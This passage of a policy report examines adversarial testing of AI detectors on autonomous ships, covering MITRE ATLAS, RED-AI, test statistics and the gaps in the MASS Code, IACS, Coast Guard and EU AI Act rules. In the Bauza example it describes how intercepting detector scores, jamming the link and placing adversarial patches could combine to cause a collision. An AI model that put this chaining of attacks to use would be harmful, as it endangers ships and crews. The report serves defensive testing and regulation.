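RED-AI tells testers to look up the latest attacks but does not list them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists known techniques for attacking AI and groups them by the attacker's aim at each step, such as gaining access or evading a model. It also contains countermeasures and case studies of real incidents and research exercises. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ways to break into ordinary computer systems.

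The MITRE ATLAS catalogue gives testers common terms for attacks, so an owner can compare reports on different vessels. But it is not specific to ships, and a tester still has to work out how an attack would affect a particular vessel. On the Bauza, for example, a false contact stops the vessel, while a missed one lets it continue. The RED-AI procedure includes this step in its scenarios. A team could use MITRE ATLAS to choose which attacks to try and RED-AI to organise the work, although neither would reveal a technique that nobody has yet described.

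RED-AI also leaves out a full test of conventional security. In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025) proposed an assessment that covers the vessel, the remote operations centre and the AI together. They ran penetration tests on real examples of each and combined the results into one case study of what an attacker could do.

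The wider view matters because weaknesses that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. On the Bauza, an attacker who intercepts the detector's scores learns how to improve a patch but does no damage. Jamming the link only hands control to the detector. A patch has no effect on the steering while an operator ashore is watching the picture. Separate tests might rate each weakness as minor, but together they could cause a collision. The 2025 case study combined results from individual tests to show how the parts of an attack could fit together, but it did not carry out the whole attack at sea.

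In *The MASS Code*, an opinion article from July 2026, Ramidi argues that remote operators should be tested in simulators with degraded sensors, broken links and conflicting contacts. Assessors would judge the operators' decisions, timing and recovery instead of their memory of procedures. Someone who has watched reliable software for weeks may be slow to take over when it fails. To test how operators respond to an attack, assessors could add a false ship or a drifting position to the ordinary faults in the same simulator and measure how long operators take to stop trusting the screen.

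### What a passed test proves

Suppose testers show a patch to a vessel on *n* separate approaches, and the detector finds the other ship every time. If the patch really works with probability *p* on each approach, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* that the result leaves reasonably open:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.*

If the patch fails in all 30 test approaches, it could still work about 10% of the time. Testers would need about 300 such approaches to lower that figure to 1%, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

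Even then, the figure applies only to that patch, in conditions like those of the test. It is also an average, and an attacker can choose conditions that favor the attack. If the patch fails at noon but works against a low sun, the attacker can wait for evening. A test that samples the weather at random is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an adversary, although it measures the risk from accidents well.

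A test result can also become outdated. The image compression that Räber and colleagues tested looked much stronger against a short attack than against a long one. A certificate based on the short attack would have become misleading once someone ran the longer one, even though the classifier had not changed. A useful test report therefore gives its date, the attacks the team tried, what the team knew about the defences and how much effort it spent. Certified defences are an exception because their proofs remain valid, but only for patches within the proven size limit.

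A second team can help to estimate what the first one missed. If one team finds *n₁* flaws, another independently finds *n₂*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is roughly

*N = n₁ × n₂ / m.*

If one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to notice the same obvious ones.

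### What the MASS Code requires

The international rules for autonomous ships contain no test of this kind. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has been in effect on a voluntary basis since July 2026. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's (2026) summary, it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Its resolution also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. IMO presented it as a means of safely integrating "AI-enabled" ships, but the Code's text does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, adversarial attacks, poisoning or spoofing.

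IMO designed the Code to be "technology neutral" and to set goals without prescribing how to reach them. Its section on cybersecurity in system design is a single sentence calling for measures against security and cyber risks, including unauthorised access. Other provisions are broad enough to cover attacks on AI if a builder or a flag state (the country that registers the ship) chooses to read them that way.

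| Provision | Attack it could cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment should include cyber incidents and events that affect several systems at once | False GNSS signals that also corrupt AIS and radar | Whether to consider deceptive images |
| The test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs" | Patches and false AIS contacts | Which attacks to try, and what counts as a pass |
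| The ship should have means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference" | Break-ins, and perhaps spoofing | Whether a printed pattern counts as interference |
| Data sources and development methods should be open to audit | Poisoned training data | Whether anyone has to look for poison |
| Data sent over the ship's links should come from authenticated sources | False commands from an intruder | How to treat what the camera records |

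Some of the Code's safeguards depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. Each autonomous function has an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which it works as intended, and should be able to detect whether it is still within that range. Typical limits are wind speed, wave height and visibility. An adversarial patch can deceive a detector on a calm, clear day, when all of these are well within limits and would not trigger a fallback state.

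The Code deals more firmly with a break-in at the remote operations centre. There should be a separate way to cut off a compromised centre, and the ship should then enter a fallback state or pass to another control station until the link is secure again. This rule is sound for a ship whose fallback state is safe without help from a model, but following it on a boat like the Bauza would hand control to the detector.

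The testing provisions are stricter than the security ones. Simulation may support a full-scale trial but should not replace it, which is sensible because many attacks work on stored pictures but fail on real objects. Ships should keep records of automated decisions for at least 30 days, which might help investigators tell whether a detector was deceived or broken. That minimum is short for a poisoned model, whose fault could stay hidden much longer.

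Ships also need regular surveys, with an extra one after major changes such as a software update that may affect security. Retraining a detector would presumably count as a major change. But if someone invents a better attack and the ship stays the same, no extra survey is required. The Code does call for testing robustness throughout the software's life, so a flag state could ask for new attack tests at each annual survey, though it would have to devise them itself.

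Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the autonomous ships group at IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, makes a similar criticism in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. He supports the goal-based approach but thinks there is a great deal of work between setting a goal and an engineer proving that a particular system meets it. His main example is the conditions at the edge of the design domain, because almost every other requirement depends on them.

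At the same meeting in May 2026, IMO took a more specific step against false AIS messages by approving the VHF data exchange system, a successor to AIS with authentication, which ships may carry instead. The rules should take effect in January 2028. Authentication would expose an outsider who broadcasts messages from a nonexistent warship, but a legitimate ship with a spoofed GNSS receiver would still broadcast a false position with a valid signature.

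### Class, American and European requirements

Ships also have to satisfy classification societies, the private organisations that survey them against technical standards. A footnote in the MASS Code refers to cyber resilience requirements from the societies' international association, IACS. Requirement E26 covers the whole ship, and E27 covers its individual systems and equipment. Both apply to new ships ordered since July 2024. They cover areas including access control, separate networks, protection against malicious software and recovery after an incident.

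These controls would hinder intruders like those who reached the tankers' machinery through office computers. They do little against an adversarial patch, because the camera, network and software all keep working as designed. Methods for assessing the AI itself are still to come. gCaptain describes assessing software integrity and AI as a much harder task for classification societies than the one shipyards face.

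The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule, in force since July 2025, covers American-flagged vessels and many port facilities, but not foreign-flagged ships. As published, it gives owners until July 2027 to appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a plan. It also requires staff training, incident reports and penetration tests, but it sets no test for whether an attacker can deceive a trained model.

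Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The article sets no limit on how often such attacks may succeed.

The EU AI Act affects ships only indirectly. Most of it does not apply to marine equipment and certain other products, because they have their own safety laws. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) explains that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. Makers of ship detectors would therefore meet Article 15 through a future equipment standard.

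As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set August 2027 as the start date for its rules on high-risk AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. The choice of date is less decisive because neither date creates a marine testing standard by itself.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The MASS Code excludes warships, so neither covers the vessels with the most capable enemies. Navies can set their own requirements, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

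### Whether to make attack tests binding now

IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code, start drafting a binding one in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. By then, builders will have had more than five years to deliver autonomous ships without a binding international test of their AI. gCaptain points out that a ship ordered in 2026 may still be in service in the 2050s.

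The European Commission argues for faster action in a draft for IMO, saying that the framework for autonomous ships will not provide adequate ways to assess an AI system's robustness or cybersecurity. Without common criteria, certifiers have to refuse approval or grant it on inconsistent grounds. The draft proposes performance standards, to be finished in 2028, for AI with a safety function in navigation and communication equipment. The standards would be a recommendation and would cover resilience to "malicious interference". Manufacturers would bear the burden of proof, and shipowners would not have to buy new equipment. The standards would also help crewed ships, which may carry the same AI in their radar or chart displays.

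Part of the opposing case is that prescriptive regulations "can be a huge barrier for efficiency and safety", as Panos Stavrakakis, the other co-chair of the engineers' group, says in IMarEST's *MASS Code*. For example, if a rule on adversarial testing specified one set of patches, builders would train their detectors on those patches. Every ship could then pass the test but remain easy to deceive, because that training might give no resistance to stronger attacks, as Li and colleagues found with square patches.

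Opponents can also point out that the published sea trials involve very few boats, and that nobody knows what failure rate a ship could safely tolerate. The known intrusions on ships exploited ordinary network equipment, so inspectors' time might be better spent checking that crews have installed updates.

These objections are strong against a fixed pass mark but weaker against compulsory testing. A rule could prescribe the testing procedure without specifying the attacks. The builder would hire an independent team, tell it how the defences work, and give the flag state a confidential report on what the team tried and what succeeded. The team would repeat the tests after each retraining and at set intervals. RED-AI already contains most of these steps. The cost would be hardest on makers of small boats. A builder could also look for a lenient team, so the flag state would need to approve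 the testers and occasionally send a second team.

Talbot wants the industry to use the voluntary period to learn how to establish confidence in autonomous vessels "repeatedly and transparently", beyond showing that they can operate. Attack tests on a few dozen ships would give the drafters far more evidence in 2028 than they have now from the Bauza and its small stand-in. But if only builders with good results volunteer them, the drafters will get too favourable a picture, so flag states would do better to ask everyone who applies for a certificate to submit results.
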